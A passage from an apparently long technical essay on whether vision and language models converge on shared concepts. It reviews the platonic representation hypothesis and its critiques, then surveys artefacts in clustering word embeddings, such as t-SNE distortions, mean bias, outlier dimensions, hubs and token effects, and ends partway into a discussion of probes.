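People, like models, normally learn some concepts from language. Someone who has been blind from birth can know that bananas are yellow and that orange is closer to red than to blue. Touch doesn't convey colour, so this knowledge has to come from other people's words, or from reasoning based on them. Sighted people learn the same way about anything they have only heard about. But agreement between a blind and a sighted person about colours is poor evidence that they formed their concepts independently.

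Text contains a lot of information about how colours look. Abdou and co-authors found in 2021 that the distances between colours in language models closely match how different those colours look to people. Huh, Cheung and colleagues reproduced this result in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), then built a map of colours from how often they occur together in small photographs, without using any words. The colours were arranged in roughly the same way as in the language models.

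This is some evidence for convergence, since the photographs contain no text. Neighbouring patches of a real surface usually differ only slightly in colour, whoever takes the picture. But colour photographs record light as amounts of red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, so the map may still depend on human vision.

Shape is a better case than colour because people can learn about it through two senses. In 1688, William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking at them. If touch and sight lead to compatible representations, the person should learn to do this quickly, though not immediately. Huh and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Held and co-authors, in which children who were blind from birth did learn it quickly after gaining sight. Touch and sight evidently provide matching information about shapes,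 and language isn't needed to connect them. However, the human brain may be well suited to combining the two senses.

### Comparing pictures with text

Researchers can separate the sources of information completely by training one network only on images and another only on text. Huh and his co-authors propose that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In their analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks gradually learn to represent the things that cast them.

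*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. The more tasks a model must do, the fewer representations work well for all of them, so general-purpose models have less freedom to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation available. Networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

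Their mathematical argument extends the account of word vectors based on pointwise mutual information (PMI). Imagine that the world is a sequence of events, and that every event has exactly one image and exactly one description. Two events then occur near each other equally often in the images and in the text, so their PMI is the same in both. If each network learns vectors whose dot products match PMI up to a constant, then for any two events a and b

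image(a) · image(b) − c₁ = PMI(a, b) = text(a) · text(b) − c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the constants. The two networks would arrange the events in the same way without ever having exchanged information.

The real world doesn't meet the condition. "A robin on a branch" describes thousands of different photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and his co-authors acknowledge this and suggest that images and text can agree only to the extent that they share information. In line with this, agreement rose when they used more detailed captions.

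To measure agreement between a vision model and a language model, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model placed nearest to it. They then found the ten captions that the language model placed nearest to the picture's own caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten nearest pictures. For example, the nearest pictures to a photograph of a robin might include a wren and a sparrow, and the nearest captions might include the captions of those two pictures. If the other eight neighbours differ, the photograph scores 2 out of 10, or 0.2. The final score is the average over all the pictures.

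Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. That is well above chance, which would give just under 0.01 with 1,024 pictures, but it means that more than eight of the ten neighbours typically differ. Huh and his co-authors leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a real difference in how the models represent the world.

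### Recalibrating the scores

Some similarity measures give high scores to unrelated representations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. First, when models represent each item with thousands of numbers and there are only about a thousand items, unrelated vectors can line up by chance. Larger models have longer vectors, so their scores rise even if they have learned nothing in common. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

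Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and then measure the similarity again. They repeat this many times to find the score, τ, that shuffled data exceeds only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. Suppose the observed score is 0.40 and τ is 0.35. The corrected score is then only about 0.08. If the observed score is 0.16 and τ is 0.02, it is about 0.14, so the score that looked lower is actually the stronger evidence. When researchers report the best match among many layers, they must also take the best match each time they shuffle.

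Gröger and his co-authors compared 204 pairs of vision and language models and found that the correction removed most of the apparent convergence on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. For one common measure of this kind, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for the measure based on nearest neighbours, but agreement on exact distances between close items disappeared.

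They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on which items are near which others, but not on the overall shape of the space. The name refers to Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. This hypothesis is weaker than the platonic one, because two spaces with the same overall shape must have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. It would still matter for word clusters, because they depend on which words are close together.

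### How fine is the agreement?

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures are roughly the closest 1%, and they may not be very close. If the collection contains only three photographs of cars, both models will group them because no other picture is closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding millions of pictures. With more cars to choose from, a vision model may pick a car seen from the same angle, while a language model may pick a caption about the same make.

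When the collection grew from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the agreement between images and text on an item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a large collection alone doesn't break the measure. The agreement between images and text stayed stable when Koepke and her co-authors compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed number of neighbours. Images and text therefore match on broad categories but much less on which items within them are most alike. On this reading, the neighbourhoods that survived Gröger's correction were rather coarse.

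Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models don't continue the upward trend when ranked by tests of knowledge and reasoning. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole gap.

One of their results supports the platonic hypothesis more. Within single categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the agreement between images and text reached 77–85% of the agreement between vision models. It reached only 51–58% when they compared all the photographs at once. So the models do share some detail within categories. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reports that vision and language models share fine differences in meaning that follow human judgements.

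The loss of fine detail counts against the platonic hypothesis more than against the natural abstraction hypothesis. A concept such as "car" is useful because it ignores the angle a car is seen from. Two minds can share this concept and still disagree about which two cars are most alike. Coarse agreement therefore supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, but only if it comes from the world and not from people.

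### Translating without a dictionary

Another way to test whether two spaces have the same structure is to try to match them without knowing which items correspond. You could match two maps of the same country this way, even with no place names and one map turned on its side, if the coastline is irregular enough. Researchers first used this method on word vectors from different languages.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, extended the idea to vectors for whole passages of text. Their program, vec2vec, learns to convert vectors from one model's space into another's, using a million vectors from each model that come from different passages. A second network learns to distinguish converted vectors from real ones, while vec2vec learns to make them harder to distinguish. A vector converted to the other space and back must also return to where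 it started, and vectors for similar passages must stay similar.

The program worked well on questions and encyclopaedia text like its training data. Out of 8,192 candidates, the one nearest to the converted vector was correct 82–100% of the time, depending on the models. The program did much worse on medical records, where accuracy for one pair of models fell from 84% to 1%. The shared structure it found was therefore partly specific to the kind of text.

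Jha's team describe their result as support for a strong form of the platonic hypothesis. But all the models had learned from text, mostly the same kinds of text. Such models should have similar spaces under either view, so the vec2vec result doesn't show whether the similarity comes from the world or from the language people wrote.

Translating between images and text is more informative. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) found that vec2vec barely beat chance at this, so they developed a method that relies on clusters. It sorts the images into 30 groups and the captions into another 30, then pairs the groups so that the relations between them match as well as possible. If two groups of images are close together, the corresponding groups of captions should be too. After repeating this with different samples, the method uses the paired groups to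 rotate one space into line with the other, then refines the fit.

For each image, the researchers calculated the share of other captions that ended up closer to it than its own caption. The average over 21 pairs of models was 0.154, compared with 0.5 for random matching, so the correct caption would rank about 154th out of 1,000. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, scores 0.0006. The new method also correctly labeled 47.4% of small photographs from ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing.

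These matches are rough, but the method was not given any images paired with their captions, so the relations between broad groups of images must resemble those between broad groups of captions. This is compatible with the finding that relations between clusters vary from one language to another, because captions mostly describe visible scenes, whereas Lewis's team included thousands of abstract words. Partial agreement may also be enough to work out which groups correspond.

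### Who took the photographs?

Image collections are less independent of human concepts than they seem. People decide what to photograph, where to stand and which pictures to keep. They then choose which ones to put in an encyclopaedia or a training set, and often add captions or labels. Even a network that learns without labels learns from photographs that people chose to take.

People often photograph birthday cakes when the candles are lit, so cakes and candles appear together in photographs, as they do in stories about birthdays. A vision model and a language model could learn exactly the same association between them, although people eat most cakes without candles. The mathematical argument for convergence doesn't rule this out, because its probabilities describe the events that people record. If people record the same biased selection in pictures and in words, both models will converge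 on that bias.

Language also affects some vision models directly. Huh's team found that CLIP's representations matched those of language models more closely than other vision models' did, which isn't surprising since CLIP learned from captions. The match weakened after further training to classify ImageNet images, so training on labels chosen by people doesn't always bring a model closer to language models.

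Models may also agree because their networks share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained weights represented their inputs more similarly than trained models did. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and shared patterns in text. This is a serious problem for comparisons between two language models, since untrained networks may preserve similarities already present in the input. It is less of a problem for comparisons between images and text, because a picture's pixels and its caption's letters have no obvious similarities to preserve.

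The agreement between vision and language models also depends on the picture. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) reports that it can be up to twice as high for images that different vision models represent alike as for other images. This may be because there are few ways to represent some things in the world, or because photographers compose some pictures so clearly that any network will pick out the intended subject. Comparing posed photographs with frames taken at random from a fixed camera could separate these explanations.

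### Would convergence prove that there is one set of concepts?

Even if image and text models agreed perfectly, the world might not have a single correct set of concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the platonic hypothesis, that models converge on a shared statistical description of whatever produces their data, from a strong reading, that they recover the structure of reality. The paper argues that the hypothesis doesn't yet meet the standard for the strong claim. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that different kinds of data lead to similar representations but sees no good reason for the platonic interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what the representations are converging to.

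The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each kind of animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's world consists largely of differences in warmth, and a bat's of echoes. Koepke and her co-authors think that vision and language models also have different perceptual worlds that partly overlap. If so, learners could form similar concepts because their data covers the same small part of reality. Current models mostly learn from records of things that people can see and care about. Networks trained on the motions of galaxies might form concepts that are just as similar to each other but useless for sorting animals.

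A defender of natural abstractions can accept this. The hypothesis is only that learners who need to predict the same distant things will tend to use the same summaries, which doesn't require one vocabulary for every purpose. A bat detects a tree by echoes and a person by sight, but both have to predict where its trunk and branches will be as they move around it. The tree's shape and position are a good summary for both, and that summary needn't include echoes or colours.

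This reply is convincing for solid objects, which affect many kinds of creature in similar ways, but less so for "weed" or "pet", because a plant is a weed only if people don't want it there. The reply also implies that learners will agree only if they have similar things to predict. Image and text models do, largely because people photograph and write about the same things, so their agreement can't show how a learner with different interests would group things.

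### A learner that nobody has taught

The most direct way to test between the two views would be to train a model on sensor data that no person had selected or labelled. Researchers could place instruments at random points in forests, fields, rivers and towns, leave them running for years, and keep all the data. The instruments would record visible light, heat, vibration, chemicals in the air and sounds outside human hearing.

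The model would learn to predict what one instrument records from what others recorded far away or much earlier. This task fits the definition of distant information and doesn't reward the model for learning human categories for their own sake. After training, researchers would sort the model's internal vectors into clusters and only then identify what had been in front of the instruments. They could compare these clusters with human categories using the same measures of agreement as for word clusters.

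On the convergence view, the model should separate birds from trees, and perhaps trees from bushes, even in places where people rarely go. On the copying view, its clusters should match human categories little better than those of an untrained network with the same design. Remote places matter because towns are full of objects that people made to fit their concepts. A model could discover chairs in a town simply because factories make so many chair-shaped things.

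The test would be sharper in cases where languages disagree. If one language has a single word where another has two, a model's clusters can't match both. If the clusters in many models matched the same division, and this happened in many such cases, that would be evidence that those divisions come from the world. If the models split about evenly, or their clusters followed some third division, the languages' divisions probably come from their speakers.

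Existing research is far from this. Huh and colleagues point out that robots are expensive and slow, which limits how much varied data they can collect. The existing systems most similar to the proposed learner may be world models, networks that predict how their surroundings will change after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence between such models as largely unexplored.

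People would still have to choose the instruments and design the network, so the experiment couldn't remove every human influence. A poor match with human categories could also mean only that the network was too small or the record too short. Researchers could check this by training an identical network on the same amount of ordinary photographs and video. If the second network found the human categories and the first didn't, the most likely explanation would be that human selection had put those categories into the data.

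## Which clusters are produced by the method and not learned?

A cluster is an artefact if it is produced by the procedure used to find it, and its resemblance to a human category is then not evidence about the world or about human writing. Most artefacts have causes simple enough to reproduce with made-up data.

### Groups where there are none

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, whatever the data. Suppose 1,000 points are evenly spaced on a line from 0 to 1. The algorithm cuts the line in half when K, the number of groups, is 2 and into fifths when K is 5, even though no gap between neighboring points is wider than any other.

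Researchers often judge groups by their silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its own group, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

S = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all the points ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups are barely separate. The two halves of the evenly spaced line score about 0.63, which looks like good evidence for two groups even though the line has no groups. So the score needs a baseline, such as the same algorithm's score on data with a similar spread but no groups.

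Shani and colleagues set the number of clusters (K) in advance, so their clusters can't show whether a model's representation space has gaps between groups. Testing Wentworth's claim that natural concepts are discrete therefore requires a method that can find no boundaries.

An informal experiment, *Mapping the semantic void II*, looked at the space between words in GPT-J, an open language model from 2021. It moved in ten steps from the vector for "radio" to the vector for "laundry", and at each step had the model define the point as if it were a word. The definitions were about broadcasting up to the midpoint. The next was about a place for buying and selling, and the rest were about washing. Most pairs of words had a similarly sharp border.

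The method would produce sharp borders even without the discrete concepts that one would expect to cause them. The model always gave its most probable wording, so a gradual shift in the probabilities would look like a sudden switch when one wording overtook another. A fluent definition of a point also doesn't show that there is a concept there. GPT-J defined the point about halfway from "broccoli" to the average of all the vectors as a member of the British royal family.

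### Islands on a map

People can't picture a space with hundreds of dimensions, so researchers often use programs such as t-SNE and UMAP to draw it in two dimensions. Related words then appear as separate clusters, which can look more convincing than a table of numbers.

For each point i, t-SNE turns distances into the probability that another point j is its neighbour:

p(j given i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σ²)

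The sum covers all the other points k, and σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. The program then moves the points on the page until the probabilities calculated from their positions there match the original probabilities as closely as possible. If every squared distance grows by the same amount, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.

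Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that t-SNE can draw a map with perfect clusters from data with almost none. Their proof uses the fact that adding the same number to every squared distance doesn't change the map. Suppose words in the same group are 1 apart and words in different groups are 2 apart, which gives a silhouette score of 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20 and lowers the score to about 0.015, but t-SNE draws the same map.

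They also altered real measurements from 2,638 cells in this way. The clusters in the altered data were much less separate, but every cell kept the same neighbours in the same order, and the resulting map was almost the same. A map of words can therefore show correctly which words are nearest to "robin" while greatly exaggerating the gap between birds and everything else.

Small changes to the data can also change a map dramatically. Bergam and his co-authors started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart. By changing the squared distances by no more than 1%, they could make t-SNE produce strikingly different maps, and UMAP was similarly unstable. In another test, they mapped vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points designed to disrupt the map halved the original articles' silhouette score on it.

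t-SNE can also miss clusters that the data contains, and *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026), t-SNE correctly separated two groups of points on a 20-dimensional sphere but lost the arrangement within each group. So the position of "robin" within a cluster of birds on a t-SNE map may be a poor guide to how typical a bird it is.

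Earlier proofs show that t-SNE displays groups as separate clusters if they are far enough apart in the original high-dimensional space. A t-SNE map is therefore a reasonable way to find candidate clusters, but measuring how separate they are requires the distances in the original space.

### When every pair looks similar

Take a large number of random vectors with 768 numbers each, all of length 1. The cosine similarity between two of them is close to 0, with a typical spread of 1/√768, or about 0.036. Now add the same vector, of length 2, to all of them. If s is the original similarity of two vectors, and the common vector is at right angles to both, the new similarity is

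(4 + s) / 5 = 0.8 + 0.2s

Suppose we add a common vector of length 2 to many random vectors of length 1 whose cosine similarities are about 0. The dot product of any two new vectors is about 4, which comes from the common vector, and the squared length of each new vector is about 5. All the pairs now have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, with a spread of less than 0.01, although the vectors are as random as before. The average of all the new vectors is almost exactly the common vector, because the random parts cancel out. Subtracting this average brings the similarities back to about 0.

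We can't interpret a similarity score of 0.8 between two words until we know what unrelated words score in the same space. If unrelated words score 0.1, then 0.8 is a very close match. In the example, however, two words picked at random score 0.8. A pair that originally scored 0.5 would now score 0.9, and a pair that scored −0.5, pointing in clearly different directions, would now score 0.7. A researcher who treated any pair above 0.7 as a cluster would put almost the whole vocabulary into one cluster.

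Real models can come close to this example. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) used a language model to turn transport research papers into vectors, and the median similarity between two papers was 0.833. After the study subtracted the mean, removed the strongest remaining direction and rescaled each dimension, the median fell to −0.010.

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found that the sentence vectors from each of 38 models contain a common vector, which is nearly the same whatever the language or prompt. When all vectors have length 1, the average similarity between two of them is the squared length of their mean. In the models they examined most closely, the longest mean had a length of 0.85, which implies an average similarity of about 0.72. Another model's mean had a length of 0.19, which implies an average similarity of about 0.04. The sample overstates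 how common large means are, because the researchers deliberately added models that had them.

The way models train is part of why their word vectors shift together in one direction. At each step, training moves the vector of the correct next word towards the current context and the vectors of all other words away from it. These movements would cancel out on average if the steps had the same scale for every word. But Adam, a widely used training algorithm, adapts the scale for each word separately. According to *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025), this helps cause the shared shift. Using the same scale for every word suppressed the shift in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

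Older models such as BERT also give unrelated words similar vectors. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that the average similarity of random pairs of words was between 0.10 and 0.13 for word2vec and GloVe, but about 0.51 in BERT's eleventh layer. If Lake and Murphy's BERT similarities came from a similar layer, the 0.48 between the river's "bank" and "treasury" was no higher than the average for random pairs. The fall in similarity between "bank" and "shore" when the sentence was about money is still informative, because both scores have the same baseline.

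A common vector mainly undermines claims about absolute similarity. It leaves the order of a word's neighbours mostly intact, and it doesn't change the straight-line distances that k-means uses, unless the researcher first rescales the vectors to the same length. But it can distort tests that compare similarities. One such test, for social bias, checks whether one set of words is closer than another to, say, pleasant words. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) warns that a shared direction can shrink or inflate the differences this test measures. In the 768-dimensional example, a difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.1.

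### A few numbers that outweigh the rest

A few dimensions with much larger values than the others can completely change the order of a word's nearest neighbours. Suppose 767 of the numbers in a word's vector are about 1 in size and the last is 30 in size. The last number contributes 900 to the squared length, and the others together contribute about 767. Two such vectors that are otherwise unrelated have a cosine similarity of about 0.54 if their large numbers have the same sign and about −0.54 if the signs are opposite.

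Timkey and van Schijndel found single dimensions that dominate the similarity between words in GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and one other model. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension accounted for over 99% of the average similarity between random words. They also removed the largest dimension from each model and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. The new similarities explained 99.8% of the variation for word2vec, but less than 5% for BERT's eleventh layer. Most of the apparent differences in similarity in that layer had therefore depended on one of its 768 dimensions.

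The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. This made similarities in the older models agree better with human judgements.

Newer models also have large dimensions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layers of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Of the several thousand dimensions in each model's last layer, between 4 and 38 had extreme values for most inputs. When the researchers set all the other dimensions to zero, one model, Pythia, predicted "the" for about 30% of the 50,000 test passages. In most of the models, the large dimensions helped to predict common words.

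Word frequency can affect similarity in ways that have little to do with meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel cite a 2015 study by Schnabel and co-authors, which found that static embeddings contain a lot of information about frequency and that this biases cosine similarity. Training also adjusts a common word's vector far more often than a rare word's, so vector length can depend on frequency. Cosine similarity ignores length, but k-means uses straight-line distance, which is affected by it. Two vectors that point the same way are 4 apart if their lengths are 1 and 5, and k-means could put them in different clusters because of length alone.

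### Words that are close to everything

Random points in a space with many dimensions are all roughly the same distance apart, so a point slightly nearer the centre can be among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Researchers call such points hubs. For random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, a point 10% nearer the centre is typically closer to any given point than 99% of the others are. The disruptive points in the BBC maps worked in much the same way.

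In *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs among the tokens of five language models. Using the vectors with which each model scores possible next tokens, they listed each token's ten nearest neighbours and counted how many lists each token appeared in. The table shows the count for the biggest hub in each model. The last column uses vectors rescaled to the same length, which gives the same neighbours as cosine similarity.

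| Model | Lists containing the biggest hub, ordinary distance | Same, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75,630 | 9,633 |
| OPT 6.7B | 49,567 | 17,868 |
| OLMo 7B | 16,758 | 153 |
| Mistral 7B | 15,492 | 5,908 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 7,010 | 480 |

In OPT, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one token was a near neighbour of almost all the others. Hubs like this were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces, fragments of computer code and a placeholder called "madeupword0000". These can't be close in meaning to thousands of words. Hubs aren't inevitable, since OLMo had almost none after rescaling. The crowding of distances doesn't explain all of them, because three of the models had hubs among their tokens without it.

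A published list of neighbours may hide this problem if the researcher has removed the junk but kept ordinary words that act as hubs. One check is to count how often each word appears in other words' lists. Another is to accept two words as neighbours only if each is in the other's list. Llama's biggest hub has only ten words in its own nearest-neighbour list, so this second check would keep at most ten of its 75,630 links.

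### Spelling in the vectors

Language models often split rarer words into several tokens, and words that share a token start with part of their representation in common. GPT-4o and Llama 3 both split the French words "morphine" and "aspirine" so that each ends in the token "ine". These two words are related in meaning, but many words that share a token aren't.

*Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient* (Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, 2025) tested the effect in 17 languages. It used static word vectors from the program fastText as a standard of similarity and compared them with three measures from language models. These were GPT-4o's ratings of how closely words were related, GPT-4o's choices of the odd one out from three words, and the similarity of Llama 3's internal vectors. The table shows how well each measure correlated with fastText.

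| Measure | Pairs that share a token | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings | 0.054 | 0.220 |
| Llama 3's internal vectors | 0.135 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4o's odd-one-out choices | 0.264 | 0.381 |

The models' similarity scores matched fastText's less closely when words shared a token. Such words are often rare, and models may have learned less about them, which could explain some of the drop. But rarity alone wouldn't explain why dissimilar words received high similarity scores when they shared a token. FastText also builds its vectors partly from pieces of words, so the comparison may underestimate the effect of shared tokens.

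The effect is probably small for the common English words used in most studies of concepts. Haslett and colleagues excluded English because only one or two of the 2,000 English pairs shared a token. The effect matters more for rare words and for comparisons between languages.

### Neighbours that change with the sample

When a word is rare, its neighbours can depend on which texts happened to be in the collection. In the earlier example of "cat", "dog" and "car", "cat" occurred 8 times with "fur", compared with 5.33 expected by chance. Another sample of the same size could easily have contained 5 or 11 such pairs, since a count of 8 typically varies by about √8, or 2.8. If the expected number stayed at 5.33, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) would range from −0.09 to 1.04. With 100 times as much text, it would range only from 0.53 to 0.63.

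Even a huge collection of text doesn't solve this for words that rarely appear in it. Training adds further variation, because programs such as word2vec start with random vectors and pick random pairs for comparison. Two runs on the same text can therefore give a rare word different neighbours.

Retraining on the same text shows how much the random choices matter. Measuring the effect of the text itself requires training on different samples, as Lewis and colleagues did with separate parts of Google Books. If "robin" has "wren" as a neighbour in 19 of 20 samples but "juncos" in only 3, the link to "wren" is much more likely to reflect how people generally write about birds.

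### Controls, and what each can refute

A researcher who finds that a model's clusters match human categories can recalculate the match under six conditions. The table starts with the cheapest.

| Control | Procedure | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Second similarity measure | Repeat the analysis with another measure, such as rank correlation, or after standardising the dimensions | The words are close in the model's space, and not just by one formula |
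| Matched random groupings | Compare the categories with random groups of the same sizes and similar word frequencies | The match depends on the category's meaning |
| Held-out words | Make all the choices using some words, then test on others | The result applies to words beyond those used to find it |
| Untrained network | Give the same words to a network with the same design and tokens but random weights | The model learned the structure |
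| Repeated runs | Train several times, with different random starts and different samples of text | The neighbours are a stable feature of that kind of text |
| Shuffled text | Train on the same words in random order | The structure comes from which words occur together |

The second measure has to be able to give a different result from the first. Cosine similarity and straight-line distance, for example, always rank neighbours in the same order when the vectors have the same length. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) pairs average cosine similarity with a more independent measure, how evenly the vectors spread across all the dimensions. Adding the same vector to all of them changes their average cosine similarity but not their spread, so comparing the two measures helps to distinguish a shared shift from vectors that use only a few dimensions.

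Adjusted mutual information corrects for group size but not for word frequency. Suppose the birds in the earlier eight-word example are all rare words and the furniture words are all common. A program that sorts words by frequency would match the human categories perfectly. Comparing its result with random groups that have the same mix of common and rare words couldn't separate frequency from meaning, because the only such grouping is the original one. If each category instead had two common and two rare words, there would be 18 such groupings, so a random one would match perfectly one time in 18. A convincing test needs many more words, with common and rare ones in every category.

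Testing on held-out words guards against scores inflated by trying many options. Shani and colleagues reported each model's agreement with human categories at its best layer. If the scores of 32 layers differed only by independent noise with a typical size of 0.02, the best would still be about 0.04 above the average. The gain would usually be smaller in practice because real layers resemble their neighbours. Choosing the layer using half the words and scoring it on the other half would remove this gain. The same applies to choosing K, the similarity measure or the sentence in which the words appear.

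An untrained network is especially useful for finding the effects of tokens, because two words that share a token share part of their input before any learning. It can also show effects of the network's design, since *Convergence Without Understanding* found high similarity between language models with random weights. Researchers need the same control for sparse autoencoders, which can find plausible features even in untrained networks. Random groups can also reproduce some of the geometry reported for categories.

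Training a model on shuffled text tests different things depending on how the words are shuffled. Shuffling words across the whole collection keeps their frequencies but removes information about which words occur together, so clusters that still form can't come from shared contexts. Shuffling words only within sentences keeps most of the information about shared contexts but removes the grammar, so clusters that still form don't depend on word order. Few researchers can afford to retrain a large model this way, but they can test whether a small model with the same design produces the same clusters.

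A cluster that passes all six tests probably reflects something the model learned about how people use words. None of the tests can detect whether it reflects the writers' categories more than the world's.

### Removing too much

Frequency, co-occurrence and spelling are facts about language that a model may be right to learn, so removing their effects completely can also remove part of what a researcher wants to study.

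Ren and colleagues compared several corrections on five of their models. The mildest removes only the direction of the common vector. The strongest, called full whitening, rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, on a large set of tasks.

| Model | Length of mean | Remove mean direction | Remove a random direction | Full whitening |
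|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | 0.00 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | −0.02 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base | 0.59 | +0.23 | −0.01 | −1.79 |
| Nomic | 0.59 | +0.08 | −0.03 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.64 |

Removing the mean vector's direction slightly helped the models with a large mean, but whitening made every model worse. Removing the direction in which the vectors varied most, after subtracting the mean, helped about as much. In three of the models, these two directions were almost at right angles, so it isn't clear that the mean vector was the only problem.

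Whitening may do harm because it gives weak directions as much weight as the strongest ones, and the weak directions in word2vec had no obvious theme. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that spreading embeddings more evenly doesn't improve every task, and cites 2023 research showing that it doesn't necessarily improve clustering.

The large dimensions that distort cosine similarity can also be useful to the model. When Macocco's team set them to zero, one version of Qwen predicted the next word correctly 32.2% of the time, down from 49.9%. Removing the same number of random dimensions made almost no difference. Removing the large dimensions hardly affected two of the eight models, so a researcher has to check each model separately.

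Some hubs are useful. Nielsen and colleagues found a second kind of hub when they looked at which next tokens a model assigned high probability. These hubs were common words and punctuation marks, and they changed with the type of text. Pythia was right 39% of the time when it predicted one of them, compared with 28% for other tokens. Removing these hubs would remove knowledge about language, unlike removing the junk tokens from a list of neighbours.

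Spelling also affects how people process words. Haslett's team found that people recognise a word faster after reading another that ends with the same token, and that other shared endings don't fully explain this boost. People also sometimes respond to a word with one that sounds similar, such as "urinal" for "diurnal". A model that ignored spelling would be less like people in this respect, although its word similarities might be a better guide to meaning.

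Word frequency is the hardest case because it may affect both people's judgments and the model's clusters. People may rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin partly because they see and read about robins more often. If a model's agreement with typicality ratings disappears after a correction for frequency, the agreement may have been an artefact, or the correction may have removed something that people and the model had both learned. Comparing birds whose names are about equally common would help, because word frequency couldn't explain any agreement that remained.

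## Do models use these clusters when they compute?

A cluster can pass every test for artefacts and still make no difference to what a model does. Imagine a small network that stores two numbers for every animal: a bird number, which is 1 for birds and 0 for other animals, and a feather number, which is 1 for animals with feathers and 0 for the rest. When asked whether an animal has feathers, the network uses only the feather number. The bird number separates birds from other animals perfectly, but changing it would not change the network's answers.

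A language model's vectors could group bird names together without the model using that category when it computes. Finding the cluster shows that an analyst can decode the category from the vectors. To show that the model relies on the category, the analyst has to change the vectors and see whether the output changes as expected if the model were using it.

### What a probe can show

Researchers often decode categories with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. A linear probe for "bird" multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds the results, and labels the vector "bird" if the total is high enough.

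A linear probe can easily separate items into groups when their vectors are long. Each internal vector in Google's Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, and a linear probe can almost always divide up to 2,305 such vectors into any two groups. It could therefore fit all 1,049 items in Shani and colleagues' set even if the "bird" labels were assigned at random.

Testing the probe on new words would expose this, but researchers often test it on new sentences that contain the same words. A probe that has memorised an arbitrary label for "robin" can then repeat it. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for memorisation with a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe scores 97% on real categories and 95% on random labels, most of its success could be memorisation, whereas a score of 55% on random labels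 would mean the vectors probably do contain the category.

Even then, the model may not use it. A probe trained on the small network's bird number would pass its control task easily.

### Categories as shapes

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) proposed a theory connecting the arrangement of categories with a model's predictions. A language model predicts the next word by taking the dot product of a vector for the text so far with an output vector for each word. The larger the dot product, the more probable the word. The researchers start by asking what they could add to the text's vector to make an animal word more likely without changing anything else.

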